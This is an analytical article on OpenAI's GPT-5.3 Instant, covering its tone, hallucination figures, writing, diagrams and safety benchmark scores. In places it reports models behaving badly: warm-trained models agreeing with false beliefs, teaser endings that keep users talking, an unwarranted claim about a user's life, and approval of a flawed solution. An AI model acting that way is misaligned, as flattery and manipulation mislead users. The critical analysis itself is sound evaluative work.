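GPT-5.3 Instant's new opening is better because it refers to people in general and doesn't suggest that this user feared being broken. But OpenAI exaggerates when it says the model "jumps straight into the answer", because the first sentence still contains reassurance. More reassurance follows, including a section on why dating in San Francisco is harder for "high-quality people".

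The line about New York is stranger, because the prompt doesn't mention a move. The prompt also doesn't include anything about what the user wants from a partner, yet the model lists those wants after the phrase "Based on how you talk about relationships".

ChatGPT can use details from past chats, which might explain both statements. In January, OpenAI made it better at finding those details for Plus and Pro users. If an OpenAI employee ran the prompt from a personal account, GPT-5.3 Instant may have had access to details of a real move. That would make the comparison hard to interpret, because GPT-5.2 Instant's reply shows no sign of the same information and includes a question about the user's age range. OpenAI doesn't say whether GPT-5.3 Instant had this information. If it didn't, its reply included a made-up fact about the user's life.

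The example supports OpenAI's claim only narrowly, by showing that the new model can avoid one particularly irritating opening. It doesn't show that GPT-5.3 Instant makes fewer unwarranted assumptions, since its claims about the user are more specific than the older model's and the prompt supports none of them.

The question is also a poor test of unnecessary reassurance, because someone who asks why they can't find love may well be unhappy, and a little sympathy would be reasonable.

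### Burnt toast and forgotten bags

TechRadar's *These 5 prompts really showed how ChatGPT 5.3 still has plenty of 'cringe'* tested GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3 Instant on minor problems. When the reviewer wrote, "I just burned my toast," GPT-5.2 replied that one burnt slice "does not define your life or your abilities". When asked whether it was joking, it insisted it was serious. GPT-5.3 Instant said that "burning toast happens to everyone", then gave much the same advice.

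The reviewer also asked what to do about forgetting reusable grocery bags. GPT-5.2's answer included the line "You're not a terrible person." GPT-5.3 Instant gave solutions sooner, but still included a remark about how easy it is to feel a little guilty. When asked about a smelly dishwasher, it listed the likely causes right away, then added soothing remarks about how annoying the problem can be.

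TechRadar concluded that the new model was more concise and less heavy-handed, but still offered comfort too readily. Its toast example is better evidence than the dating example because a prompt about toast doesn't call for emotional support. However, the evidence comes from one reviewer, who deliberately chose prompts likely to bring out the problem.

The quieter model didn't suit everyone. In a later post in *Please don't retire GPT-5.1 Thinking*, a user described a close, partly role-played conversation with GPT-5.5 Thinking and praised its "mutuality", which they said 5.3 had lacked. Removing stock reassurance wouldn't give that user the closeness they wanted, and might make the model feel more distant.

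### Teaser-style phrasing

Teaser-style phrasing hints at more content at the end of a reply to keep the user talking. OpenAI's examples include "If you want…", "You'll never believe…" and "I can tell you these three things that…".

Three of the four GPT-5.3 Instant samples in OpenAI's own announcement offered the user more at or near the end of the answer. The answer about Kyle Tucker's baseball contract offered to explain why the off-season "felt quieter than expected despite huge implications", and called this an interesting signal about the sport's next phase. The dating answer ended with "If you want a sharper take", followed by a question about what kept going wrong. The archery answer also used "If you want", and offered a "much more interesting" calculation. The fourth sample, a poem, had no such offer.

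GPT-5.2 Instant's baseball and dating answers also ended with "If you want" offers. GPT-5.3 Instant's dating answer opens differently but ends with the same kind of offer.

Some offers to continue aren't teasers. The archery answer asks for the distance and type of bow because the model needs them for a better calculation. The baseball offer is harder to defend. The user had asked about the sport's future, so if the quiet off-season matters to that future, it belonged in the answer. A teaser can also make a user on a plan with a message limit use another message to see what the model left out.

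On 16 March, 13 days after launch, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to improve its "follow-up tone" and reduce teaser-style phrasing. The release note has no figures or before-and-after examples, so it is hard to say how well this worked. The speed of the update suggests that OpenAI considered the teaser-style endings a fault. The update probably didn't eliminate unwanted follow-ups, because OpenAI again promised fewer unnecessary follow-up questions with the next default model in May.

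### What users could adjust

Users who disliked the default tone could change it in ChatGPT's personalization settings:

- **Base style:** a ready-made personality. In November 2025 the main choices were Default, Friendly, Efficient, Professional, Candid and Quirky. Cynical and Nerdy were also available, but OpenAI withdrew Nerdy on 17 March 2026 and moved its users to the default.
- **Characteristics:** separate controls, added in December 2025, for more or less warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, and headers and lists.
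- **Custom instructions:** the user's own written requests about how ChatGPT should reply.

Since November 2025, changes to the personality and custom instructions have applied immediately to all chats, including old ones.

ChatGPT had no separate control for reassurance. Turning down warmth might have reduced it, but could also have removed a friendly tone that the user liked. A custom instruction such as "Don't comment on my feelings unless I mention them" would have been more precise. Either way, the user had to know about the settings and bother to change them, so the default still mattered most.

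Custom instructions, much like a system prompt, give the model extra text to follow. OpenAI can change a system prompt quickly and reverse the change just as easily, because the model itself stays the same. But the model keeps its trained habits, which can reappear when it follows the instruction poorly. Retraining takes more work and can have side effects on its other behavior, but it changes the model itself, so the new habit no longer depends on an instruction.

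OpenAI tried a new system prompt for GPT-5.2 Instant in January. Its February update probably changed the model itself, because the update also applied to the API, where developers normally write their own system prompts. GPT-5.3 Instant was also available through the API on launch day. Anyone with access could have compared the two models there without ChatGPT's system prompt, but OpenAI published no such comparison.

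### Whether warmth makes answers less reliable

A warmer tone could make a model less accurate as well as annoy people. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this on five models, including OpenAI's older GPT-4o. They rewrote replies from real chatbot conversations to be warmer, with more empathy and validating language, while trying to keep the content the same. They then trained each model on the rewritten replies and compared it with the original on questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

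The original models had error rates between 4% and 35%, depending on the task. The warm versions made more errors, especially when the user was sad or mistaken:

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.43 percentage points |
| The question and admiration or deference toward the model | 5.24 points |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 points |
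| The question and a false belief | 11 points |
| The question, a false belief and an expression of emotion | 12.1 points |

In one example, a user says they feel down and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm model sympathizes and agrees.

The warm models wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length only reduced the average increase in error rate from 7.43 points to 6.99. The researchers also trained three of the models on a "cold" style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The changes in their error rates ranged from a 13-point fall to a 3-point rise, so the warm models' extra errors probably came from the warm style and not from retraining in general.

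This is good evidence that training for warmth can reduce accuracy, but weaker evidence about GPT-5.3 Instant, because OpenAI was trying to remove unwanted reassurance, not all warmth. The cold version of GPT-4o was about as accurate as the original, so a plainer tone doesn't necessarily improve accuracy, though it seems to do little harm.

*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), a preprint, also tested asking two models to be warm through a system prompt, which is closer to what a ChatGPT user does by adjusting the tone. The effects were smaller and less consistent than with training, but errors still rose by up to 14 percentage points for one model and 12 for the other when the user stated a false belief. Someone who turns up ChatGPT's warmth might therefore get slightly worse answers, though the study did not test ChatGPT's own controls.

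Warmth can also affect how readily people believe a wrong answer. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that answered half of them incorrectly. Participants could check its answers with web search or other chatbots. Some got neutral answers, and others got the same answers in a warm style that opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis, and ended with an offer to explore the topic further.

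Participants' odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high with the warm chatbot as with the neutral one (*p* = .030). Someone with a 30% chance of accepting a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot would have about a 47% chance with the warm one. But Yazan and colleagues found no significant effect on how often participants chose the correct answer or whether they checked other sources. They tested many relationships, so one result at this significance level could be due to chance.

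The study's warm chatbot complimented people and offered to continue, but it didn't reassure them that they weren't broken. The finding is therefore more relevant to GPT-5.3 Instant's "If you want" endings than to the reassurance OpenAI removed.

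## Factual accuracy and answers from the web

OpenAI tested GPT-5.3 Instant's accuracy on two sets of prompts, with and without web search. One set covered fields where mistakes are costly, such as medicine, law and finance. The other came from ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, with identifying details removed. OpenAI reported these reductions in hallucinations:

| Test | With web search | Without web search |
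|---|---|---|
| Medicine, law and finance | 26.8% | 19.7% |
| Conversations flagged by users | 22.5% | 9.6% |

OpenAI compared the model with unnamed "prior models". VentureBeat took this to mean the model's predecessor, probably correctly. VentureBeat led with the largest figure, "up to 26.8%", and left out the smallest.

### What a 26.8% reduction means

All four figures are relative reductions, so their practical importance depends on how often the older model was wrong. OpenAI published no starting rates with the release. The launch system card has no section on hallucinations, so the announcement is the only source for the figures. With invented starting rates, the same 26.8% cut could mean either of these:

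| Invented starting rate | Rate after the cut | False claims avoided per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.3% | 27 |
| 2% | 1.5% | 5 |

The figures also don't show whether the model was more accurate with search than without it. Suppose the older model's error rate was 5% with search and 12% without. The percentage reductions OpenAI reported for medicine, law and finance would lower those rates to 3.7% and 9.6%, so the larger percentage reduction, the one with search, would have removed fewer errors.

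OpenAI gave no sample sizes or margins of error. This matters most for the 9.6% figure. If the older model had made errors in 20% of 1,000 answers, a 9.6% reduction would leave errors in about 18%, and that difference could easily be due to chance. With the same sample size, a 26.8% reduction would be less likely to be due to chance.

### Errors per claim and errors per answer

In the March announcement, OpenAI mentions "hallucination rates" without specifying whether it counted false claims or answers containing errors. If an answer makes ten factual claims and one is false, the error rate per claim is 10%, but counting by answer marks the whole answer as having an error.

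The choice of error measure can change the result considerably. Aigazine, reporting on OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2, wrote that GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were incorrect about 0.8% of the time, while 5.8% of its answers contained at least one major error. The figures for GPT-5.1 Thinking were 1.5% and 8.8%. The newer model's error rate was therefore 47% lower on the first measure and 34% lower on the second.

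If errors were independent, an answer with *n* claims and an error rate of *p* per claim would have a 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> chance of containing at least one error. With a 2% error rate and ten claims, about 18% of answers would contain an error. Cutting each answer to eight claims would lower that to 15% without making the model more reliable about any particular fact.

GPT-5.3 Instant's health answers were slightly longer than its predecessor's at launch, so shorter answers probably don't explain the March result for medicine. They might explain part of the result in other fields.

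### How a model checks another model's facts

In May, OpenAI described its method in more detail in the system card for GPT-5.5 Instant. A language model with web access checked each answer for factual errors, and OpenAI calculated error rates per claim and per answer. The March tests probably worked in much the same way, since two of the three prompt sets used in May match the earlier descriptions.

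Web access lets the grader look up a drug dose or a court ruling instead of relying on its training. Without it, a grader trained on similar text might share the tested model's errors and mark them correct.

A grader can still miss errors. If it missed half of them for both models, the percentage reduction would stay the same, because both error rates would be halved. Mistakes that favor one model would distort it. For example, a chatbot might copy a false claim from a website, and the grader might find the same website and accept the claim. That would make answers written with web search look more accurate than they were. OpenAI could have checked for this by having people review a sample of the grades, but it described no such check in either document.

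### Why flagged conversations aren't typical

Most users don't flag factual errors, and they can flag only the errors they notice. A wrong date for a famous battle is easier to spot than a wrong dose for an unfamiliar drug. The flagged conversations therefore overrepresent mistakes that users can recognize, and they leave out the many conversations without errors.

The selection also favors newer models. If two models each get 10% of all questions wrong, but mostly different questions, a test made from the first model's mistakes would make the second look far better, even though both are equally accurate overall. OpenAI drew its flagged conversations from users of "prior models", so some of the improvement on this test could come from how the questions were selected. Based on OpenAI's descriptions, the medicine, law and finance test is less open to this objection.

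OpenAI acknowledged in May that these tests were deliberately difficult and didn't measure the average ChatGPT user's experience. The May tests also included a third set of prompts, representing ordinary ChatGPT conversations involving many facts. That set is probably the closest of the three to everyday use, but the March announcement has no result for it.

None of the outside tests covered so far measured how often GPT-5.3 Instant's statements were false. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested its advice on medical urgency, and VentureBeat reported OpenAI's figures without running its own test.

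### The baseball example

OpenAI published the old and new models' answers to one question about baseball to show that the new model used the web better. The user asked which signing of the 2025–26 off-season was the biggest and what it meant for the sport's future.

GPT-5.2 Instant named Juan Soto's contract with the New York Mets, but Soto had signed it in December 2024, one winter before the one in question. It then gave four reasons why the deal mattered, including its effect on the price of young stars and on players' bargaining power. It even listed Kyle Tucker among "future free agents", players who would later be free to sign with any team.

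GPT-5.3 Instant's answer named Tucker and gave his contract with the Los Angeles Dodgers as $240 million over four years. It linked the deal to the concentration of talent in a few rich teams and to a possible labor dispute between owners and players.

OpenAI wrote that the older answer felt "staler" and was less relevant. That is too kind, since the answer named the wrong signing.

GPT-5.2 Instant may have made the mistake because it relied too heavily on its search results. Soto's record contract, worth $765 million over 15 years, received enormous coverage, so a search for baseball's "biggest signing" could easily return pages about it. A model that summarized those pages would give the wrong answer unless it used its background knowledge to notice that a deal from December 2024 can't belong to the 2025–26 off-season.

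But GPT-5.2 Instant may instead have made the mistake by answering from memory and relying too little on the web. Its knowledge stopped in August 2025, after Soto's signing and before Tucker's. Its answer also lacks the long lists of links that OpenAI described as a symptom of over-reliance on search. OpenAI doesn't show which pages either model read, so we can't tell from this example which explanation is right.

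The newer model's knowledge also stopped in August 2025, so it presumably learned about Tucker's contract from the web. It could have drawn on older knowledge for much of its discussion of team finances and labor disputes. OpenAI said it wanted the model to combine web results with existing knowledge in this way.

### Checking the newer answer

The answer's arithmetic is right, since $240 million over four years is $60 million a year. Some of its other claims don't hold up as well:

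- It calls this the highest annual salary ever for a position player (one who isn't a pitcher) at signing. Shohei Ohtani's $700 million, ten-year contract with the Dodgers averages $70 million a year before adjusting for deferred payments. The claim works only if Ohtani, who both hits and pitches, doesn't count, or if the deferred money is discounted.
- It gives Fernando Tatis Jr. as an example of the era of contracts lasting 10 to 13 years. His lasted 14.
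- It announces that an era of shorter contracts "is here". Soto had signed for 15 years only one winter earlier, and a single four-year deal is weak evidence of a new era.

The third problem is the most important because the user asked about baseball's long-term outlook. GPT-5.3 Instant used background knowledge to make the news more meaningful, but it also presented one contract as a trend. A fact-checking model might not count that as an error, because it is a matter of interpretation.

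The error rate per claim would also be a misleading measure of the older answer. Much of what GPT-5.2 Instant wrote about Soto was true or at least arguable, so the rate might be fairly low, but the answer was almost useless to someone asking about the 2025–26 off-season. The newer answer contains mistakes too, but it names the right player and gives a reasonable idea of why the deal mattered.

### Guessing and admitting ignorance

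A model that doesn't know an answer can guess or say that it doesn't know. Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 out of 100 questions. The first guesses on the other 30 and gets 6 right. The second guesses on only 10, gets 4 right, and admits that it doesn't know the other 20. These are their invented results:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Admits ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses every time | 76 | 24 | 0 |
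| Guesses selectively | 74 | 6 | 20 |

The first model would score higher on a test that counted only correct answers. Most people would be better off with the second, especially for medical or legal questions, because it gives 18 fewer wrong answers and only two fewer correct ones.

OpenAI's March figures count hallucinations, so blind guessing doesn't improve them in this way. But they don't show why the model made fewer errors. The reduction could have come from more knowledge, better searches, or more questions left unanswered. OpenAI didn't report how often the model responded that it didn't know the answer.

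The figures also don't measure how convincing the remaining errors were. In a hypothetical case, an older model makes 100 false claims and hedges half of them. Readers believe 80% of the unhedged false claims and 40% of the hedged ones, so they believe 60. A newer model makes 26.8% fewer false claims but hedges none of them, so readers believe about 59. Readers believe almost as many false claims as before, even though the newer model is more accurate.

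This example assumes that the model drops honest expressions of doubt. Dropping a warning to use archery equipment responsibly wouldn't make a false claim about arrow speed more convincing.

GPT-5.3 Instant scored higher than its predecessor on HealthBench's criteria for hedging when nobody could resolve the uncertainty, which is some evidence that it kept its useful hedges, at least at launch. HealthBench covers only health conversations, and OpenAI published nothing similar for law, finance or general knowledge.

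The baseball example shows that a model can give many warnings and still be overconfident. GPT-5.2 Instant had a reputation for excessive caution, yet it wrote about Soto without hedging. It was cautious about harm in its archery answer but not about getting a date wrong in its baseball answer. GPT-5.3 Instant began its baseball answer with "The clear answer to this question", which would have made a wrong name even more misleading.

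GPT-5.3 Instant mishandled an algebra problem in an example OpenAI published in May. A user uploaded a worked solution to √(*x* + 7) = *x* − 1 and asked whether it looked okay. The model first called it "clean and correct". It then found that the user's answer, *x* = 3, didn't work, but still described the algebra as fine and wrongly concluded that the equation had no real solution.

The equation does have a solution, (3 + √33)/2, or about 4.37. The user had made a mistake moving terms from one side to the other. If GPT-5.3 Instant couldn't find that mistake, it should have said that something was wrong but that it didn't know where. Instead, it gave a false final answer without expressing any doubt.

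GPT-5.5 Instant also began by approving the user's work, but then found the error and solved the equation. OpenAI chose this example to make the newer model look better, so it doesn't show how often GPT-5.3 Instant made such mistakes.

### How later models compare

Two months later, OpenAI reported a larger improvement with GPT-5.5 Instant. It said the new model made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on prompts about subjects such as medicine, law and finance, and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims in especially difficult conversations that users had flagged. These figures are more informative than the March ones because OpenAI named the older model and specified that it was counting claims. But the launch post still doesn't give the older model's error rates or say whether the models could search the web.

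The reduction per answer may have been smaller than 52.5%, because GPT-5.5 Instant wrote longer answers, at least on health questions. Longer answers usually contain more claims that could be wrong.

Better accuracy can also make people less careful. Axios warned that the more accurate and personal default model could lead people to rely more on ChatGPT. For example, if 10% of answers are wrong and a user checks half of all answers, about 5% will be wrong and unchecked. If the error rate falls to 5% but the user stops checking, 5% will still be wrong and unchecked.

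The August models reduced errors further. In OpenAI's test of financial, medical and legal prompts, GPT-5.6 Luna gave about 62% fewer answers containing any factual error than GPT-5.5 Instant, and GPT-5.6 Sol gave 68% fewer. These reductions can't be combined with the 52.5% from May to compare either model with GPT-5.3 Instant, because the May figure counts claims and the August figures count answers.

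OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), the system card for those models, includes results for all three sets of prompts. These are the approximate reductions in factual error rates compared with GPT-5.5 Instant:

| Prompts | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult medical, legal and financial prompts | Over 60% | 60% |
| Conversations flagged by users | 30% | 60% |
| Conversations involving many facts | 30% | 60% |

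Luna and Sol were about equally reliable on medical, legal and financial questions. On the other two question sets, Luna's error rate was about 70% of GPT-5.5 Instant's, and Sol's was about 40%. On questions like those, free users, who got Luna, could therefore expect roughly 1.75 times as many errors as Plus and Pro subscribers, who got Sol.

OpenAI's release note for GPT-6, which took over ordinary chats in October, gives no accuracy figures for GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna.

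## Writing and diagrams

OpenAI described GPT-5.3 Instant as better at "resonant, imaginative, and immersive prose" for drafting fiction, polishing passages and exploring ideas. The only evidence in the announcement is a pair of poems. Even a clearly better poem would be weak evidence about fiction, because a short poem needs only a few good images and doesn't test whether the model can keep characters and plot consistent for pages.

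OpenAI's guide for business customers recommended the model for internal narratives, launch notes, scripts and long drafts that should feel "less templated". It suggested asking for two drafts of a staff announcement, one plain and one more narrative, but included no drafts by either model. On 9 April, OpenAI said GPT-5.3 Instant Mini, the fallback model, wrote better than the fallback it replaced, but again gave no sample.

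### The mailman poems

OpenAI asked both models for a short poem, with an emotional impact, about a Philadelphia mailman's last rounds before he retires. They had much the same ideas. Both poems have rowhouses, stoops, a light load, somebody waving, and the man's hands at the last stop, which makes them easy to compare:

| Part of the poem | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant |
|---|---|---|
| The stoops | "remembering his footsteps" | One has a "chipped blue rail" |
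| What he has carried | "this city in his bag" | "births, apologies, court summons" |
| The goodbye | Neighbors wave "as if rehearsing" it | A woman tells him, "You'll be missed" |
| His hands | Tremble from "the tenderness of leaving" | "the old practiced fold of the wrist" |
| The last image | "a life built one small delivery at a time" | A lid closing, with a sound like a door |

OpenAI is right that the newer poem has more concrete detail. The best detail is the court summons, because a mailman also brings people bad news, and a greeting card about his retirement would leave that out. GPT-5.2 Instant's poem rules out old age as the reason his hands tremble, then names the emotion outright. The older model also introduced its poem as having "a quiet emotional punch", which is for the reader to decide, while GPT-5.3 Instant began without an introduction.

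OpenAI's praise for the newer ending is harder to accept. The lid sounds like "something gentle ending", which explains the emotion nearly as plainly as "tenderness" does. An emoji of an open mailbox (📬) follows the final word, "shut". This is a strange ending for a poem that OpenAI praised for its restraint, and OpenAI's assessment doesn't mention the emoji.

The newer poem also leaves it unclear whether the mailman took the woman's letter. She is holding it when she waves, and he nods "but keeps walking". He may be too moved to stop, or the model may have lost track of the letter. The poem never mentions Philadelphia either, although its rowhouses suit the city, which has a Mercer Street like the one in the poem.

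The newer model's poem also had the advantage of length. It has 134 words and the older model's has 89, which left more room for details like the blue rails and postcards. Most readers would probably still prefer the newer poem, at least without the emoji.

### What one pair of poems can show

Like OpenAI's other one-reply examples, the poems don't show how often either model wrote this well, and they would be even weaker evidence if OpenAI chose them after seeing the results. If the two models were equally good, each winning half of all comparisons, and OpenAI tried ten prompts, the newer model would have a 99.9% chance (1 − 0.5<sup>10</sup>) of winning at least once, and OpenAI could publish its most flattering result. The announcement doesn't mention how many prompts OpenAI tried.

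A better test would give both models many prompts, hide which model wrote what, and ask readers which version they prefer. If readers preferred the newer model's writing 60% of the time, about 200 comparisons on different prompts would be enough to detect that preference four times out of five. The testers would also have to remove introductions like "Here's a compact poem", since a regular ChatGPT user might recognize the older model from them.

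Dogra (2026), in *New Update Makes GPT-5.3 Instant More Useful For Everyday Tasks*, ran a much smaller test, giving both models three prompts resembling OpenAI's own. One asked for a short poem about war over oil and natural resources. Dogra didn't see much difference between the replies. The comparison wasn't blind, and one poem from each model is no better a sample than OpenAI's, but Dogra had less reason than OpenAI did to choose a flattering example.

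Dogra suggested that OpenAI might have removed occasional bad replies, so users would notice the change only after getting an awkward reply from GPT-5.2 Instant. This makes sense for refusals and lectures, which appear in only some replies. It fits the writing claim less well, because the "more range and texture" OpenAI promised ought to be visible in an ordinary poem.

### How a text model draws

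GPT-5.3 Instant could take in images but produced only text, so it couldn't draw a diagram directly. It could write code that other software would turn into one. Mermaid is a popular notation for this. Its software checks the code's syntax, arranges the boxes and lines, and draws them. The model's code specified what the diagram contained, but the model had little control over the layout and normally didn't receive the finished image.

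A diagram written as code is easy to correct, because changing a label only means changing a word. ChatGPT could also produce a diagram as a picture with a separate image model, such as ChatGPT Images 2.0, which OpenAI introduced on 21 April. Correcting a label in a picture means editing the picture or generating it again.

The Unified Modeling Language, or UML, is a standard set of diagram types for describing software. UML defines what the boxes and arrows mean, while Mermaid is one way to type them. Two UML types are especially common:

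- A **sequence diagram** shows who sends what to whom, and in what order. Time runs down the page.
- A **class diagram** shows the kinds of things a program deals with, the data each one holds, and how they are related.

Here is a sequence diagram in Mermaid for logging in to a website:

```text
sequenceDiagram
    participant U as User
    participant S as Website
    participant D as Database
    U->>S: Email and password
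    S->>D: Look up account
    D-->>S: Stored password hash
    alt Password matches
        S-->>U: Open account page
    else Password is wrong
        S-->>U: Show error message
    end
```

Mermaid draws three columns, labeled User, Website and Database. A solid arrow carries the email and password from the user to the website, and another runs from the website to the database. A dotted arrow carries back the password hash, a scrambled version of the password that is hard to turn back into the original. The website uses the hash to check the password the user typed. The `alt` block, short for "alternatives", puts a frame around the two possible outcomes.

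A class diagram for the same website could be even shorter:

```text
classDiagram
    class User {
        +String email
    }
    class Session {
        +Date expires
    }
    User "1" --> "0..*" Session : has
```

This diagram has two boxes joined by an arrow. A session is one period of being logged in. The numbers mean that each session belongs to one user, and a user can have any number of sessions. Someone logged in on a phone and a laptop would have two.

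### Errors that break a diagram and errors that don't

Small changes to the login code have very different effects:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Delete the last line, `end` | An error message and no diagram |
| Change `D-->>S` to `D-->>U` | A tidy diagram in which the database sends the password hash to the user |
| Change `S->>D` to `S->>DB` | A tidy diagram with a fourth column, labeled DB |

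The first is a syntax error. Mermaid requires an `end` for every `alt` block, so it can't parse code that lacks one. This is annoying but fairly harmless, because the user can see that something went wrong and ask for a correction.

The second error is in the meaning, and it is much worse. One wrong letter turns a normal login into a security hole, since an attacker who gets the hash can try to guess the password from it. Mermaid can't catch this because it checks the code's syntax, not whether the website would be safe.

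In the third case, the model changes the database's name partway through the diagram. Mermaid treats each new name as a new participant and adds a column for it, so the diagram shows the website requesting the account from one database and receiving it from another.

Class diagrams can also contain mistakes that don't stop them from rendering. Swapping the two numbers in the example would mean that each user has exactly one session, which any number of users can share. Replacing the whole arrow with `<|--` would make a session a kind of user.

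Reading each arrow as a sentence is a simple way to catch these mistakes. A programmer should see the problem in "The database sends the user the stored password hash," even if the arrow looked fine among nine others. This check won't help users who don't know how a login should work, and they may be the most likely to ask ChatGPT for the diagram.

### Scoring a model's diagrams

Because of these silent errors, a test of diagram skill needs at least two measurements: how many diagrams render, and how many of those are correct. Suppose two models each get 100 requests, with these invented results:

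| Model | Diagrams that render | Correct | Wrong but look fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 63 | 27 |
| B | 80 | 72 | 8 |

Model B is more useful than Model A because it produces nine more correct diagrams and users can see most of its failures. Model A would score higher on a test that checked only whether the code rendered.

Software can check whether the code renders. Correctness is harder to check because one request can have many good answers. One model might call the second column "Website" and another "Server", so comparing the code with a single reference answer would penalize harmless differences. A person or another language model could instead check a list of requirements, such as whether the diagram covers a wrong password and whether it avoids sending the hash to the user.

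The tester should also render everything with the same version of Mermaid. The notation changes over time, so code that works in one app may fail in another that uses an older version, and a difference between the apps could then look like a difference between the models.

### The claim about better diagrams

OpenAI did not advertise better UML or Mermaid diagrams in its main launch documents for GPT-5.3 Instant. The announcement, the release notes of 3 and 16 March, and the guide for business customers, which OpenAI was still updating in late May, don't mention diagrams. In the introduction to the system card, OpenAI lists faster responses, better answers from the web and fewer caveats.

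OpenAI also doesn't claim an improvement in diagrams in its release notes for organizations. For Enterprise and Edu customers, it repeated the general description of the model and added instructions for switching it on. The *ChatGPT Business* release notes go straight from 25 February to 4 March, with no entry for the model's launch.

The model could still have become better at diagrams, since a new round of post-training can improve or worsen skills that a company doesn't advertise. Confirming this would require a comparison with GPT-5.2 Instant, and the announcement has no diagram example.

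### Diagram previews and image export

An app update shortly before the release improved how ChatGPT displays diagrams, which readers could mistake for an improvement in the model. On 19 February 2026, OpenAI updated Code Blocks, the boxes in which ChatGPT shows code. The update let users edit code there, preview diagrams and small apps without leaving the chat, and review code in a split-screen view.

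Code Blocks could preview Mermaid, Vega (a notation for charts), and HTML and React (used for web pages and interactive apps), according to a post by Justin Bleuel that traeai (2026) reproduces. Bleuel called the feature an early launch, with more to come. OpenAI's note doesn't list the notations, but ChatGPT's official account shared Bleuel's post, so his list is probably reliable.

On 27 February, OpenAI began letting web users export flowcharts, diagrams and charts from Code Blocks as images. GPT-5.2 Instant was still the default then, so neither feature depended on GPT-5.3 Instant. Someone who asked for a login diagram in January and again in March might have received nearly identical Mermaid code both times, but seen it displayed as a picture only in March.

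Previews help most with syntax errors. A user can see at once that the code is broken and can fix a missing `end` in the chat. Previews help less with errors of meaning, because a neat picture can look more trustworthy than the code behind it. A colleague who receives only the exported image also can't correct a wrong arrow by changing one letter in the code.

Developers who used GPT-5.3 Instant through the API got the diagram code without ChatGPT's previews and had to render it themselves. The API would have been better than ChatGPT for comparing the model's diagrams with GPT-5.2 Instant's.

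OpenAI kept adding visual features while GPT-5.3 Instant was the default. On 10 March, ChatGPT gained interactive modules for more than 70 math and science topics, such as the ideal gas law. Users could change the numbers in a formula and see the graph change. The fixed list of topics suggests that OpenAI had prepared the modules in advance, so the model probably did not generate the graphs itself. By October, OpenAI had gone further with GPT-6, whose answers can mix text with visuals and interactive elements.

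On 28 May, soon after GPT-5.3 Instant stopped being the default, OpenAI began withdrawing canvas, an older tool for editing writing and code in a separate panel. It removed canvas from GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.5 Thinking and moved its functions into writing blocks and code blocks in the chat. Paying users could keep canvas for a while by choosing a legacy model, which by then presumably included GPT-5.3 Instant. This may have given people who liked editing a long draft beside the conversation a reason to stay with the older model.

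## What the safety tests showed

GPT-5.3 Instant did worse than its predecessor on OpenAI's tests for sexual content and self-harm, and both drops remained when OpenAI published new scores two months later. Most of the other changes were small or didn't last. The published results don't show whether the model got worse because OpenAI had trained it to add fewer caveats.

### How the Production Benchmarks work

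OpenAI's main safety test at launch was the Production Benchmarks, a set of difficult conversations based on real use of its products. The model writes the next reply in each conversation, and a grader checks whether the reply breaks OpenAI's policy. The score, called not_unsafe, is the share of replies that pass, so a score of 0.926 means that 7.4% broke the policy.

OpenAI introduced this test set because its models had nearly perfect scores on an older one. It built the new set around cases its existing models handled badly, so it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic.

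Failure rates on hard prompts can be much higher than in ordinary conversations. GPT-5.5, the reasoning model OpenAI released in April 2026, failed 17.8% of the hard harassment prompts in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). But OpenAI estimated that only about 0.056% of the model's replies in ordinary conversations, or roughly one in 1,800, might break the harassment policy. The benchmark scores are useful for comparing models, but not for estimating how often users will get a bad reply.

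### The scores at launch

These are the scores in the launch system card, with the change from GPT-5.2 Instant in percentage points:

| Category | GPT-5.1 Instant | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behavior | 0.962 | 0.965 | 0.926 | −3.9 |
| Nonviolent illicit behavior | 0.656 | 0.832 | 0.921 | +8.9 |
| Self-harm | 0.874 | 0.923 | 0.895 | −2.8 |
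| Biology | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |
| Sexual content | 0.930 | 0.926 | 0.866 | −6.0 |
| Extremism | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.981 | +0.2 |
| Hate | 0.959 | 0.851 | 0.868 | +1.7 |
| Graphic violence | 0.889 | 0.852 | 0.781 | −7.1 |

The changes look larger as failure rates. Failures on sexual content rose by about four-fifths, from 7.4% to 13.4%. Failures on nonviolent illicit behavior, which would include fraud, fell by more than half, from 16.8% to 7.9%.

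OpenAI acknowledged all four drops from GPT-5.2 Instant and wrote that GPT-5.3 Instant was on par with or better than previous launches in the remaining categories. But GPT-5.1 Instant scored 0.959 on hate, nine points higher than GPT-5.3 Instant, so the claim is wrong for that category if GPT-5.1 Instant counts as a previous launch. The score fell with GPT-5.2 Instant and recovered slightly with GPT-5.3 Instant, but the remaining gap is larger than any drop in the table's last column.

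### Simulated long conversations

The Production Benchmarks grade a single reply in a prewritten conversation. Some problems develop only gradually, such as when a model goes along with a user's delusion a little more in each reply. Before the March launch, OpenAI added tests in which a simulated user responds to each of the model's replies and tries to draw it into bad ones.

These three tests concern self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) explains that "mental health" covers signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, while "emotional reliance" covers unhealthy dependence on or attachment to ChatGPT.

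| Simulated conversations | GPT-5.1 Instant | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.832 | 1.000 | 0.985 | −1.5 |
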